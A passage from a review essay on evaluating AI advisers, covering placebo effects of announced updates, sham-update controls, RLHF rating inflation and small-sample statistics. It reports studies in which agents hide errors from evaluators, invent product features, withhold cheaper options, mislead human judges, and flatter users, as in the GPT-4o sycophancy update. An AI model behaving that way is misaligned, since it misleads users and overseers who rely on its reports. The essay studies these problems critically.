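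In the first experiment, which analysed data from 255 people, one group was told that an AI responded to their errors, another that it read stress from their webcam image, and a third that there was no adaptation. The AI was imaginary, but both groups told about it agreed more than the third that the puzzles had adapted well (4.30 and 4.00 against 3.54 out of 7). The group told that the AI responded to errors could have checked the claim, since a wrong answer should have led to an easier puzzle. They still believed it, and they rated their own performance higher than the third group did, while the webcam group did not. Neither group solved significantly more puzzles than the third.

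In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the imaginary webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without. They solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without, but in questionnaires afterwards they still said they had performed better with it.

Warnings don't reliably remove these expectations. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had people identify letters that flashed on a screen and told them that an AI, which didn't exist, was adapting the pace to their stress. About half of the 64 participants analysed were told that the system was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse. Participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, even those who had to show they understood the warning expected to perform better overall and work faster,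 though not to give more correct answers.

Here, believing the AI was on also improved performance slightly. People responded in 604 milliseconds on average when they thought it was on and 611 when they thought it was off, and they got 90.1% of the letters right instead of 89.4%. Practice made a bigger difference, cutting response times by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves. But an outcome measure that doesn't ask for an opinion can still show a placebo effect, because people who expect help may concentrate harder.

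Operators may also become less careful. *The placebo effect of human augmentation* reports that, in a study of 30 people, participants took more risks in a card game when they believed a sham brain–computer interface was enhancing their thinking. If an update notice has a similar effect on operators, some might check the adviser's recommendations less closely even though its error rate has not changed.

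*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) found much weaker effects. In the experiment, 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, which was described to them in three ways: as unassisted, as assisted by an AI that predicted their movements, and as assisted by an AI that read signals from their body.

| Average | No AI | Predictive AI | Body-signal AI |
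|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload afterwards (0–100, lower is better) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability afterwards (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |

Only the expectations differed clearly. One statistical test showed a difference in usability, but a more suitable test did not, and in any case the body-signal version scored worst. Yet in interviews, most participants described noticing some support from the AI, some called the mouse smoother or faster, and none suspected a trick.

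Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people know a mouse too well for a label to change how they rate it. The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects. Expectations would affect ratings more with an unfamiliar adviser whose mistakes are hard to see, as they did with the word puzzles, but this is a guess until someone tests it on decision support.

An agent can also change without users' opinions of it changing. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that an AI's advice influenced people's decisions differently when it took their personal context into account. Participants noticed the influence, rating it 5.20 with personal context and 4.46 without. But their ratings of the AI's response quality, intelligence and likeability, their trust in it, and their willingness to use it again did not change significantly. Unchanged ratings are therefore poor evidence that an update had no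 effect.

### The sham-update control

These experiments suggest a control condition for fine-tuning studies, in which users give feedback, are told that the agent has learned from it, and then continue with the unchanged agent. Kosch and colleagues describe the general design, which compares a new system with one that only appears to have the new function. They found 27 relevant papers in the computing literature that dealt with placebos, and only four had used such a control.

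For a fine-tuned adviser, three groups are enough to separate the announcement from the change in policy:

| Group | Feedback | What the researchers tell users | Agent used afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | Everyone gives the same kind | The feedback is for later research | Base agent |
| Sham update | Everyone gives the same kind | The agent has learned from the feedback | Base agent |
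| Real update | Everyone gives the same kind | The agent has learned from the feedback | Fine-tuned agent |

The difference between the sham and no-update groups measures the effect of the announcement, and the difference between the real and sham groups measures the effect of the new policy. In the NASA simulation, which had no sham group, users rated the fine-tuned agent 3.9 for working reliably and the base agent 3.11. If a sham group had rated its agent 3.6, about 0.5 points of the 0.8-point lead would have come from believing that the agent was learning, and 0.3 from what it learned. If the rating had been 3.1, none of the lead would have come from that belief.

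The sham update has to be convincing, so it needs the same pause and notice as the real one, and preferably an experimenter who doesn't know which agent is running. Researchers should also ask users beforehand what they expect and afterwards whether they believed the agent had been updated. In the laboratory experiment by Kloft and colleagues, only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed that an AI had been adapting the task, while 27 had some suspicions and 10 didn't believe it at all.

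Users can sometimes see that an agent has changed, which would reveal who had the real update. To control for this, another group could receive a policy that is different but no better. In the gridworld, this could have been a policy drawn at random from the bank instead of the one that best matched the corrections. If users rated the random policy as highly as the chosen one, they would be responding to the change rather than to any improvement.

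Researchers can avoid lying by telling all participants that their agent may or may not have learned from the feedback, much as patients in a drug trial know they may get a placebo. This gives all groups the same expectations, but the experiment can no longer measure the added effect of confidently announcing that the agent has learned. With either approach, it is better to run the experiment in a simulator than in a working plant, where an operator might rely on a correction that the agent never learned.

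Even with a sham group, ratings can't show whether the real update improved performance, so the researchers also have to record outcomes in every group.

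## When approval is the training target, ratings can rise without better outcomes

Unlike the fine-tuning in the NASA simulation, RLHF trains an agent to earn people's approval. If people sometimes approve of behaviour that doesn't help them, training can raise the agent's ratings by making that behaviour more common.

### Utility and appearance

We can split a user's rating into two parts:

rating = true utility + appearance

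True utility here is the rating the user would give if they knew everything relevant about what the agent did and how it turned out. Appearance is the rest of the actual rating, including the effects of confident wording, flattery, errors the user never saw, and the belief that an update must have helped. It can be negative, for example when an adviser annoys operators with a rare but necessary warning. The equation holds by definition, so it is useful only when somebody measures utility separately.

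Suppose developers fine-tune the alarm adviser on operators' approval. The new version explains its recommendations more fluently and no longer mentions that a sensor may be faulty. Operators find it clearer, but they now sometimes go to the wrong alarm. On a five-point scale, the averages might change like this:

| | Rating | True utility | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base adviser | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
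| Fine-tuned adviser | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Change | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.7 |

Someone who had only the ratings would see an improvement of half a point.

A reward model that predicts operators' approval gives the same reward for a gain in either part. Which part rises more depends on what the policy can change most easily. Better diagnosis may require information the adviser doesn't have, whereas dropping a caveat takes only a small change in wording. The penalty for moving away from the base agent may do little to discourage such a small change.

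Favouring highly rated recommendations raises both utility and appearance if the two vary independently. For example, if both are normally distributed and utility has twice the standard deviation of appearance, 80% of the expected gain in rating is a gain in utility. Utility falls when the behaviour that improves appearance also does damage, as hiding a doubtful sensor does.

Exploiting people's judgement is harder to detect than exploiting an error in the reward model. If fine-tuning produces odd behaviour that only the reward model scores highly, people who use the agent will probably notice and give it low ratings. But if it produces behaviour that people themselves overrate, their ratings go up.

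Developers might try to justify training on ratings by showing that ratings correlate with outcomes. Suppose that across many of the base adviser's recommendations, utility has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Appearance varies independently, with a standard deviation of only 0.3, because the base adviser presents good and bad advice in much the same way. The correlation between rating and utility is then 0.94, which seems like a strong reason to trust the ratings.

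Now suppose fine-tuning makes the adviser sound most convincing when its advice is weakest, so that appearance makes up for 90% of any shortfall in utility, with the same random variation as before. The correlation drops to 0.26. The developers measured the original correlation correctly, but it depended on the base adviser's behavior, which training changed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people make it a target.

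### Evaluators who see only part of what the agent does

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what RLHF does when the agent sees the whole situation but the human evaluators see only part of it. In one example, an agent installs software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log file. The agent can redirect error messages so they don't appear in the log.

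In a made-up example, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −1, leaving the software alone is worth 0, and a failure with the error hidden is worth −2, because nobody knows there is anything to fix. An evaluator who finds no mention of the software in the log thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent left it alone and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. They therefore value the log at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. If the agent did hide a failure, they overestimate it by 1.6 points and prefer it to a visible failure, which they value at −1. They would prefer the visible failure if they thought the chance of a hidden one was over 50%.

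Although the evaluator in this example is honest and consistent, RLHF trains the agent to hide errors because it maximises the value evaluators believe they are seeing. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of distortion must occur whenever RLHF settles on the wrong policy.

Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs the average value that evaluators believe it has. The difference J_obs − J equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs, while the truly best policy has the highest J. Assume that neither policy is best by both measures. The policy RLHF selects then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Evaluators must therefore overestimate it more than the truly best policy, underestimate it less, or both.

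Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation *deceptive inflation*, though the term doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive. They call it *overjustification* when an agent gives up real value so that evaluators won't underestimate it. Their example is an agent that fills the log with details the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work. The alarm adviser would be overjustifying if it interrupted operators to report every nuisance alarm it had correctly ignored.

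The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, evaluators who choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula based on what they believe happened, and events that look the same to them each time they occur. Real people are less consistent, and the team expects problems in practice to be at least as bad. But overestimation alone doesn't prove that a policy is poor. The paper includes examples in which evaluators overestimate the best possible policy and others in which they underestimate a bad one.

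In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF always chose a suboptimal policy. A version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three of them. To use that version in practice, developers would have to estimate what evaluators believe about the things they can't see.

### Training a shopping adviser on immediate or hindsight feedback

Even an evaluator who reads all of an adviser's output has to guess how the advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people base this guess partly on what the adviser told them, so an adviser can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. The team compared ordinary feedback with feedback that evaluators gave after learning the outcome.

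Their main test was an online shop. A customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and has one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, though the shop's records leave some features unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. The researchers defined true utility as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing.
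- −1 if the customer buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement.
- Otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

A customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable television was available for $1,438 therefore scores 0.77.

The researchers fine-tuned two small open language models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. All the training feedback came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The larger model played the customer, decided what to buy, and judged which of two shops had given more satisfactory service. For each setting, the team collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. In the immediate-feedback version, the judge compared the shops without information about how the purchases had turned out. In the hindsight version, it was first told whether the product met the requirement.

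Liang and colleagues call the immediate-feedback version RLHF, although a model gave the feedback. To check whether the model could stand in for people, they had 30 people judge each of 10 shopping scenarios. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice in all 10. This rules out major disagreement, but with so few scenarios the true rate of agreement could still be about 75%.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on simulated customers, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. In PPO, the adviser keeps generating new answers during training and a reward model scores them. DPO trains the adviser directly on a fixed set of comparisons.

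| Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, ratings rose and utility fell. A rating of 0.97 equals 4.94 out of 5. A utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, since no other outcome scores below zero. The rating instructions described a 5 as clear, accurate and highly helpful service, but the judge had no way to check accuracy.

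The transcripts show how the adviser earned these ratings. One customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The adviser trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 model and described it as 8K, although the shop's information didn't specify its resolution. The adviser trained with hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 model.

Utility fell further with PPO than with DPO, perhaps because PPO lets the adviser try new answers and learn which ones the reward model scores highly. Immediate feedback also raised ratings and lowered utility when the team trained advisers for restaurants and online courses.

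The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself instead of relying on the larger model, PPO training with hindsight still reached a utility of 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the adviser can't improve a simulated outcome by making false promises, because the simulator generates outcomes independently of the conversation. The simulator's errors add noise but don't reward the adviser for misleading anyone.

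### Two hundred people use the shopping advisers

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each person did one of 10 shopping scenarios, which took about five minutes. In each scenario, 10 people used the adviser trained on immediate feedback and 10 used the one trained with hindsight.

Participants could ask about the feature they needed, ask about prices, or make a decision. The advisers' replies were generated in advance. After deciding what to buy, if anything, participants rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

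| Average | Immediate-feedback adviser | Hindsight adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference in immediate ratings is about a third of its standard error, so it is not evidence that people preferred either adviser before they knew the outcome. The difference in utility is more than five standard errors. A researcher who ended the study after the first questionnaire would have concluded that the two advisers were about equally good.

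If we treat the hindsight rating as a rough measure of utility, the appearance term is 3.74 − 2.65 = 1.09 points for the immediate-feedback adviser and −0.02 for the hindsight adviser. The measure is rough because buyers learned only whether the product had the required feature, not whether they had overpaid, and people who didn't buy anything got no new information.

Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight adviser (p = 0.0005) but not for the immediate-feedback adviser (p = 0.47). The paper doesn't report the correlation coefficients, but with 100 people per adviser, these p-values correspond to about 0.34 for the hindsight adviser and about ±0.07 for the immediate-feedback adviser. So even with the better adviser, a person's immediate rating was only a modest guide to how well they had shopped.

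The human study did not include the base model, so it can't show how much either kind of training changed real customers' results. The evidence that utility fell during training comes from the simulated customers. Customers in the shop were also easy to mislead, because they couldn't check any of the adviser's claims and weren't spending their own money on a product they would have to keep. An operator who can go and inspect the coolant pump is better able to catch a false claim about it.

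Hindsight training also failed to penalize some omissions. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight adviser mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The judge would have learned that this dishwasher met the requirement but nothing about the others, so training would not have penalized the adviser for withholding the cheaper option. Lang and colleagues describe this problem, and showing evaluators the outcome removes only part of it.

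### Approval of wrong answers

An earlier experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how approval training affected people's ability to spot errors. They fine-tuned one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. In the story task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The team used two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

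For programming, the team lacked enough human judgements to train a reward model, so it instead rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The substitute reward correlated with their verdicts almost as strongly as their verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 compared with 0.63).

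People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
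|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were correct barely increased in any of the three conditions. Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' extra mistakes, because they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Those programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one case, evaluators quickly rejected a program by the base model that passed 58.3% of the official tests, but accepted the fine-tuned model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

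Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the stories, this reward did not encourage good explanations, and people often answered that they were unsure. Ratings can therefore understate an improvement as well as hide a decline. An alarm adviser that became more accurate but gave poor explanations might also lose approval.

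### A dispute over the story experiments

The story results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward models never saw the stories, so they couldn't recognise the right answer, and the model being trained usually couldn't find it. That left the model almost nothing to learn except persuasion. When the three researchers repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

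They then reran the general-preferences condition with the full stories, a newer model, and space for the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on several details of the set-up.

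*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates real evaluators, who don't have time to check a long document.

The defence is partly convincing for decision support, since operators often have to judge advice without checking everything behind it. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either limitation. The story experiments are better evidence of what happens when neither the agent nor the judge has the facts than of what RLHF normally does. The effect sizes probably don't carry over to better-designed training.

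Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so it is unknown how persuasive the corrected model's remaining mistakes would be. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would still be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result, which makes it the strongest part of the original study. Its main weakness is that the model was deliberately rewarded for passing two easy tests, so one should expect it to neglect the hard ones.

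The critics accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial products trained on user feedback.

### The GPT-4o update

One such case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

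The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

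OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, and a trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests for approving a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

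Such trials use thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The evaluation therefore overlapped with the new training signal, and a model that had learned to win approval could score well on both. A trial that also measured how good users' decisions were would have depended less on the training signal.

The case is weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also didn't report whether anyone made worse decisions, so outsiders can't estimate how much utility fell, if at all. The case does establish that favourable user feedback can lead a developer to release behaviour that it considers harmful.

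### Do people trust an adviser that agrees with them?

Users can approve of a flattering answer without trusting the adviser, since they might enjoy the compliments and still check the facts. Their approval may also fade, since OpenAI decided to withdraw its GPT-4o update after two days of monitoring that included user feedback. OpenAI published no trust ratings, so we can't tell from this case whether sycophancy increases trust.

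Bhat and Shi's reconnaissance game is a closer comparison. Trust rose sharply when the agent adopted participants' priorities, which was legitimate in that game and not flattery. But the agent often recommended what people were going to do anyway, so the result suggests that agreement alone may be enough to raise trust.

Agreement becomes a problem when the user is wrong. Suppose two alarms sound at once, and the operator picks the right one 80% of the time without help. An adviser that always endorses the operator's choice is also right 80% of the time, but it can never prevent a mistake. An equally accurate adviser whose mistakes are unrelated to the operator's would disagree with the operator in 32% of cases and be right in half of them, which would give the operator a chance to catch 80% of their own mistakes.

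An experiment on sycophancy in decision support therefore needs cases in which the user's first choice is wrong. It should also separate praise from agreement, for example by having two advisers give the same recommendations while only one compliments the user. Otherwise, users could trust an adviser more because it is pleasant, because it agrees with them on matters of preference, or because it is unwilling to correct them, and only the last of these necessarily makes the advice worse.

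### How beliefs about an agent change the feedback

People's prior beliefs about an agent can also affect the training data. In a priming experiment, Dandekar and colleagues showed some people a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving.

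People who had seen the car crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was fairly small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious one than the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The researchers collected data from 259 people but analysed only 138, or 46 per group, after attention checks and balancing. They also used only the answers in which people were extremely confident. This may have removed careless responses, but the result may not apply to people who are less sure of their preferences.

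In a separate simulation, the team varied how often an agent moved randomly near a cliff and how often the simulated labeller expected it to. When the agent moved randomly half the time, it averaged −7.36 points with an accurate labeller and −8.45 with one who assumed it never moved randomly. But accurate beliefs didn't always help. When the agent moved randomly 10% of the time, it scored 1.47 with the accurate labeller and 3.11 with the one who assumed it never did.

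These results suggest how inflated ratings could affect later training. If good presentation leads operators to believe that an alarm adviser rarely makes mistakes, they may start to prefer bolder recommendations, such as leaving a minor alarm until later. Training on those preferences would make the adviser bolder, even though its ability to recognise a minor alarm hadn't improved. Nobody in the driving experiment trained an agent on the participants' answers, so this effect remains hypothetical. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers representative examples of the current agent's behaviour, including its failures, before asking for their preferences.

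### Agents that act instead of talking

Most of this evidence comes from language models, which can make a bad recommendation sound good in many ways, such as by inventing a product feature, leaving out a cheaper option or praising the user's judgement. An agent that only decides when to take over the fuel tanks has fewer ways to make a bad decision look good, so training on approval may distort its behaviour less.

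An agent could learn to look useful even without using language. Lang and colleagues mention an earlier case in which evaluators misinterpreted the movements of a simulated robot hand. If developers had trained the agent in the NASA simulation on users' ratings, it might have learned to take over tasks when users would notice and appreciate the help, whether or not those were the right tasks.

The experiments show that approval and outcomes can diverge, but not how often they do in practice. Several used conditions that made divergence likely, such as customers who couldn't check a claim or a reward model that never saw the story. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, training on a reward model of people's general preferences improved accuracy by 23 percentage points. Fine-tuning on approval should be most useful where evaluators can recognise good advice and the agent has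 the information to provide it. In a control room, these conditions are more likely to hold for routine alarms that operators resolve within minutes than for rare faults whose consequences appear after the shift ends.

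## What small samples of ratings can and cannot establish

Chance might explain why users in the NASA simulation rated the fine-tuned agent as more reliable. Nine people rated the base agent and ten rated the fine-tuned one, and in groups this small a single person can change the result. The incentives of RLHF can't explain the difference, because the agent wasn't trained to win approval.

### The margin of error on one rating

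Singh and colleagues report that, for "The AI works reliably", the base agent averaged 3.11 (standard deviation 0.92) and the fine-tuned agent averaged 3.9 (standard deviation 0.56). The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. These figures are enough to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the 0.79-point difference. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

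1. Combine the two standard deviations, giving slightly more weight to the larger group: √((8 × 0.92² + 9 × 0.56²) / 17) = 0.75.
2. Convert the result into a standard error for the difference: 0.75 × √(1/9 + 1/10) = 0.345.
3. Multiply by 2.11, the value from the t-distribution for 17 degrees of freedom (19 people minus two averages): 0.73.

The interval is 0.79 ± 0.73, or 0.06 to 1.52, so the true difference could be negligible or as large as a point and a half on a five-point scale. If we don't assume that the two groups' answers vary equally, the interval is slightly wider, about 0.02 to 1.55.

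A single different answer would have made the interval include zero. The fine-tuned agent's published figures fit only one set of answers: two 3s, seven 4s and one 5. If one of the seven people who answered 4 had answered 3, the interval would have been −0.07 to 1.45.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With this much variation, a difference has to reach 0.73 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.3 points, any study of this size that found a significant lead for the fine-tuned agent would report a lead more than twice its true size.

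### One significant item out of fifteen

The p-value for the 0.79-point difference is about 0.035, so if the two agents' users held the same opinion, a difference at least this large would appear in about 3.5% of studies. But the trust questionnaire has 15 items, and even if opinions didn't differ on any of them, an average of 0.75 items per study would pass the usual 5% threshold. When we repeat the calculation for every item, only "The AI works reliably" has an interval that excludes zero, which is about what chance alone would produce.

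The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 15 items, the threshold becomes 0.0033, and the p-value of 0.035 is far above it. The corrected interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.0. Bonferroni is strict when items overlap, as these do, but the less strict Holm method starts with the same threshold and gives the same answer. A team can avoid the correction by naming one item as its main outcome before collecting data.

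*Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) examined 110 papers on human–robot interaction that used questionnaires of this type. About 11% tested individual items without correcting for the number of tests. When the reviewers applied a Bonferroni correction to those papers' published p-values, an average of 40% of the results lost significance. The conclusions may still have been right, but the evidence for them was weaker than it looked.

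Schrum and colleagues recommend combining at least four related items into a scale instead of testing each item separately. Across the six items about reliability and competence, the fine-tuned agent leads by only 0.24 points. Singh and colleagues don't report how the six answers varied together. If the answers were unrelated, the 95% interval would be about −0.09 to 0.57, and it would be wider if people who gave a high mark on one item tended to do so on the others. The interval includes zero in both cases, so the combined score doesn't establish a lead.

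Selective reading makes the problem worse. The study makes 39 comparisons between the two learned agents: 15 trust items, eight fluency items, seven workload scores, three ratings during the session and six performance measures. A reader looking for results that favor the fine-tuned agent will find some. But the second-largest difference on the trust questionnaire, relative to its margin of error, is for "An AI malfunction is likely", where the fine-tuned agent did worse.

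The same calculation applies to performance. The fine-tuned agent's users missed 11.0 percentage points more of the faults on the gauges and lights, with an interval of 1.1 to 20.9. Relative to its margin of error, this difference is about as large as the one in the reliability rating, and it isn't conclusive either. Singh and colleagues report it as significant, but their U of 64 falls short of the 70 needed for significance with groups of nine and ten. Still, anyone who finds the uncorrected rating persuasive should find the extra missed faults about equally persuasive.

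### Treating answers as measurements

Averaging ratings treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and as the same for everyone. In a study reported in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people rated a simulated robot's movements using as many categories as they wanted. They chose between four and 12, and often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar scores in the simulation. Such differences in how people rate are still present, but hidden, when everyone uses a fixed five-point scale.

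Schrum and colleagues advise caution with averages of single items, and cite simulations in which t-tests gave too many false positives in samples of five to 15. Rank tests such as Mann–Whitney use only the order of the answers. Three sets of answers fit the base agent's published average and standard deviation, and comparing them with the fine-tuned agent's answers gives exact Mann–Whitney p-values of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06. The median answer is 3 in all three sets and 4 for the fine-tuned agent. So the choice of test matters less here than the number of items.

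### Using each person as their own baseline

Since all 19 participants also rated the rule-based agent, subtracting that rating would remove each person's stable scoring habits. The 19 ratings of the rule-based agent on "The AI works reliably" add up to 67, which is compatible with very different results:

| | Fine-tuned group | Base group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the learned agent | 3.90 | 3.11 | 0.79 |
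| *If the groups rated the rule-based agent alike* | 3.50 | 3.56 | −0.06 |
| Change from the rule-based agent | +0.40 | −0.44 | 0.84 |
| *If the fine-tuned group was more generous* | 3.80 | 3.22 | 0.58 |
| Change from the rule-based agent | +0.10 | −0.11 | 0.21 |

Subtracting each person's baseline rating from their later rating doesn't always improve precision, because the baseline rating contains noise too. If people's ratings of the two agents correlate at 0.8, the margin of error falls from 0.73 to about 0.46. At a correlation of 0.5 it stays the same, and at 0.3 it rises to 0.86. A regression that uses the baseline rating to predict the later one is safer, with margins of about 0.44, 0.63 and 0.70 at the same three correlations.

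Singh and colleagues compared the rule-based agent with a learned one using the Mann–Whitney test, which assumes that the two sets of scores come from different people. But everyone who used a learned agent also scored the rule-based one. A test on the difference between each person's two scores, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, would have suited the data better.

If all 19 people had used both the base and the fine-tuned agent, and their two ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would have been about 0.36, half the actual one. But order matters more in a paired design, because people judge the second agent against the first. If ten people are each assigned an order independently at random, at least seven will get the same order about a third of the time. Researchers can prevent this by assigning equal numbers of people to each order.

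Novelty can also raise ratings. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment with two touch devices in which perceived novelty largely accounted for how attractive and pleasant people found them. A new agent may therefore get higher ratings in a short study than it would after a month in a control room.

Users who know which agent is supposed to be better may rate it accordingly. A sham update helps separate the effect of this expectation from the effect of the new policy. Where users can't avoid noticing which agent they have, *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) suggests keeping them unaware of the study's hypotheses, measuring their expectations, and having someone analyse the data without knowing which group is which.

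Repeated ratings from one person are no substitute for more people. The ten users of the fine-tuned agent gave 70 ratings of trust during their sessions, one after each of seven blocks. The number of independent ratings they are worth is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of ratings, m is the number per person, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people. If ρ is 0.5, the 70 ratings are worth about 17 or 18. An analysis that counts all 70 as independent would make the margin of error half as wide as it should be.

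### No significant difference does not mean equally safe

Users of the base agent failed to keep the fuel tanks in range 10.2% of the time, and users of the fine-tuned agent 11.1%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +15 percentage points, so the study is too small to establish whether fine-tuning made a difference to this task. The data don't rule out that it more than doubled the failure rate.

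To show that a new agent is acceptably safe, researchers need a *non-inferiority test*. They choose a margin M, the largest increase in failures they would accept, and test whether

failure rate of new agent − failure rate of old agent < M

The new agent passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below the margin, M. If M is 5 points, the fuel-tank result is inconclusive because the interval extends to 15.

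*Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that medical researchers have to justify the margin and set it while planning the trial. The margin is the loss of effectiveness they would accept in return for other benefits, such as lower cost or greater convenience. For the alarm adviser, it should depend on how much harm a missed alarm does. If researchers choose the margin after seeing the data, they can always find one that the agent passes.

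The test also needs its own sample-size calculation. Axelsson notes that researchers commonly aim for a 90% chance of passing a treatment that is truly no worse, while ordinary trials usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. With as much variation as in the fuel-tank results, a 5-point margin would require about 180 users per group, or about 280 if the new agent were truly 1 point worse and so still within the margin.

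Even then, the result depends on which agent is used for comparison. Users of the simple rule-based agent failed on the fuel tanks only 5.4% of the time, so an agent could match the base agent and still be much worse than the rule-based one. Losses can also accumulate over repeated updates. If developers test each monthly version against the previous one and accept a loss of up to half a point, the agent could be 6 points worse after a year without ever failing a test. Comparing every version with the same reference prevents this.

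Careless experiments favour the new agent in a non-inferiority test. If users ignore both versions of the agent, the two will look equally safe. Axelsson also warns that researchers often present inconclusive trials as evidence of equivalence.

### Failures too rare to appear in the study

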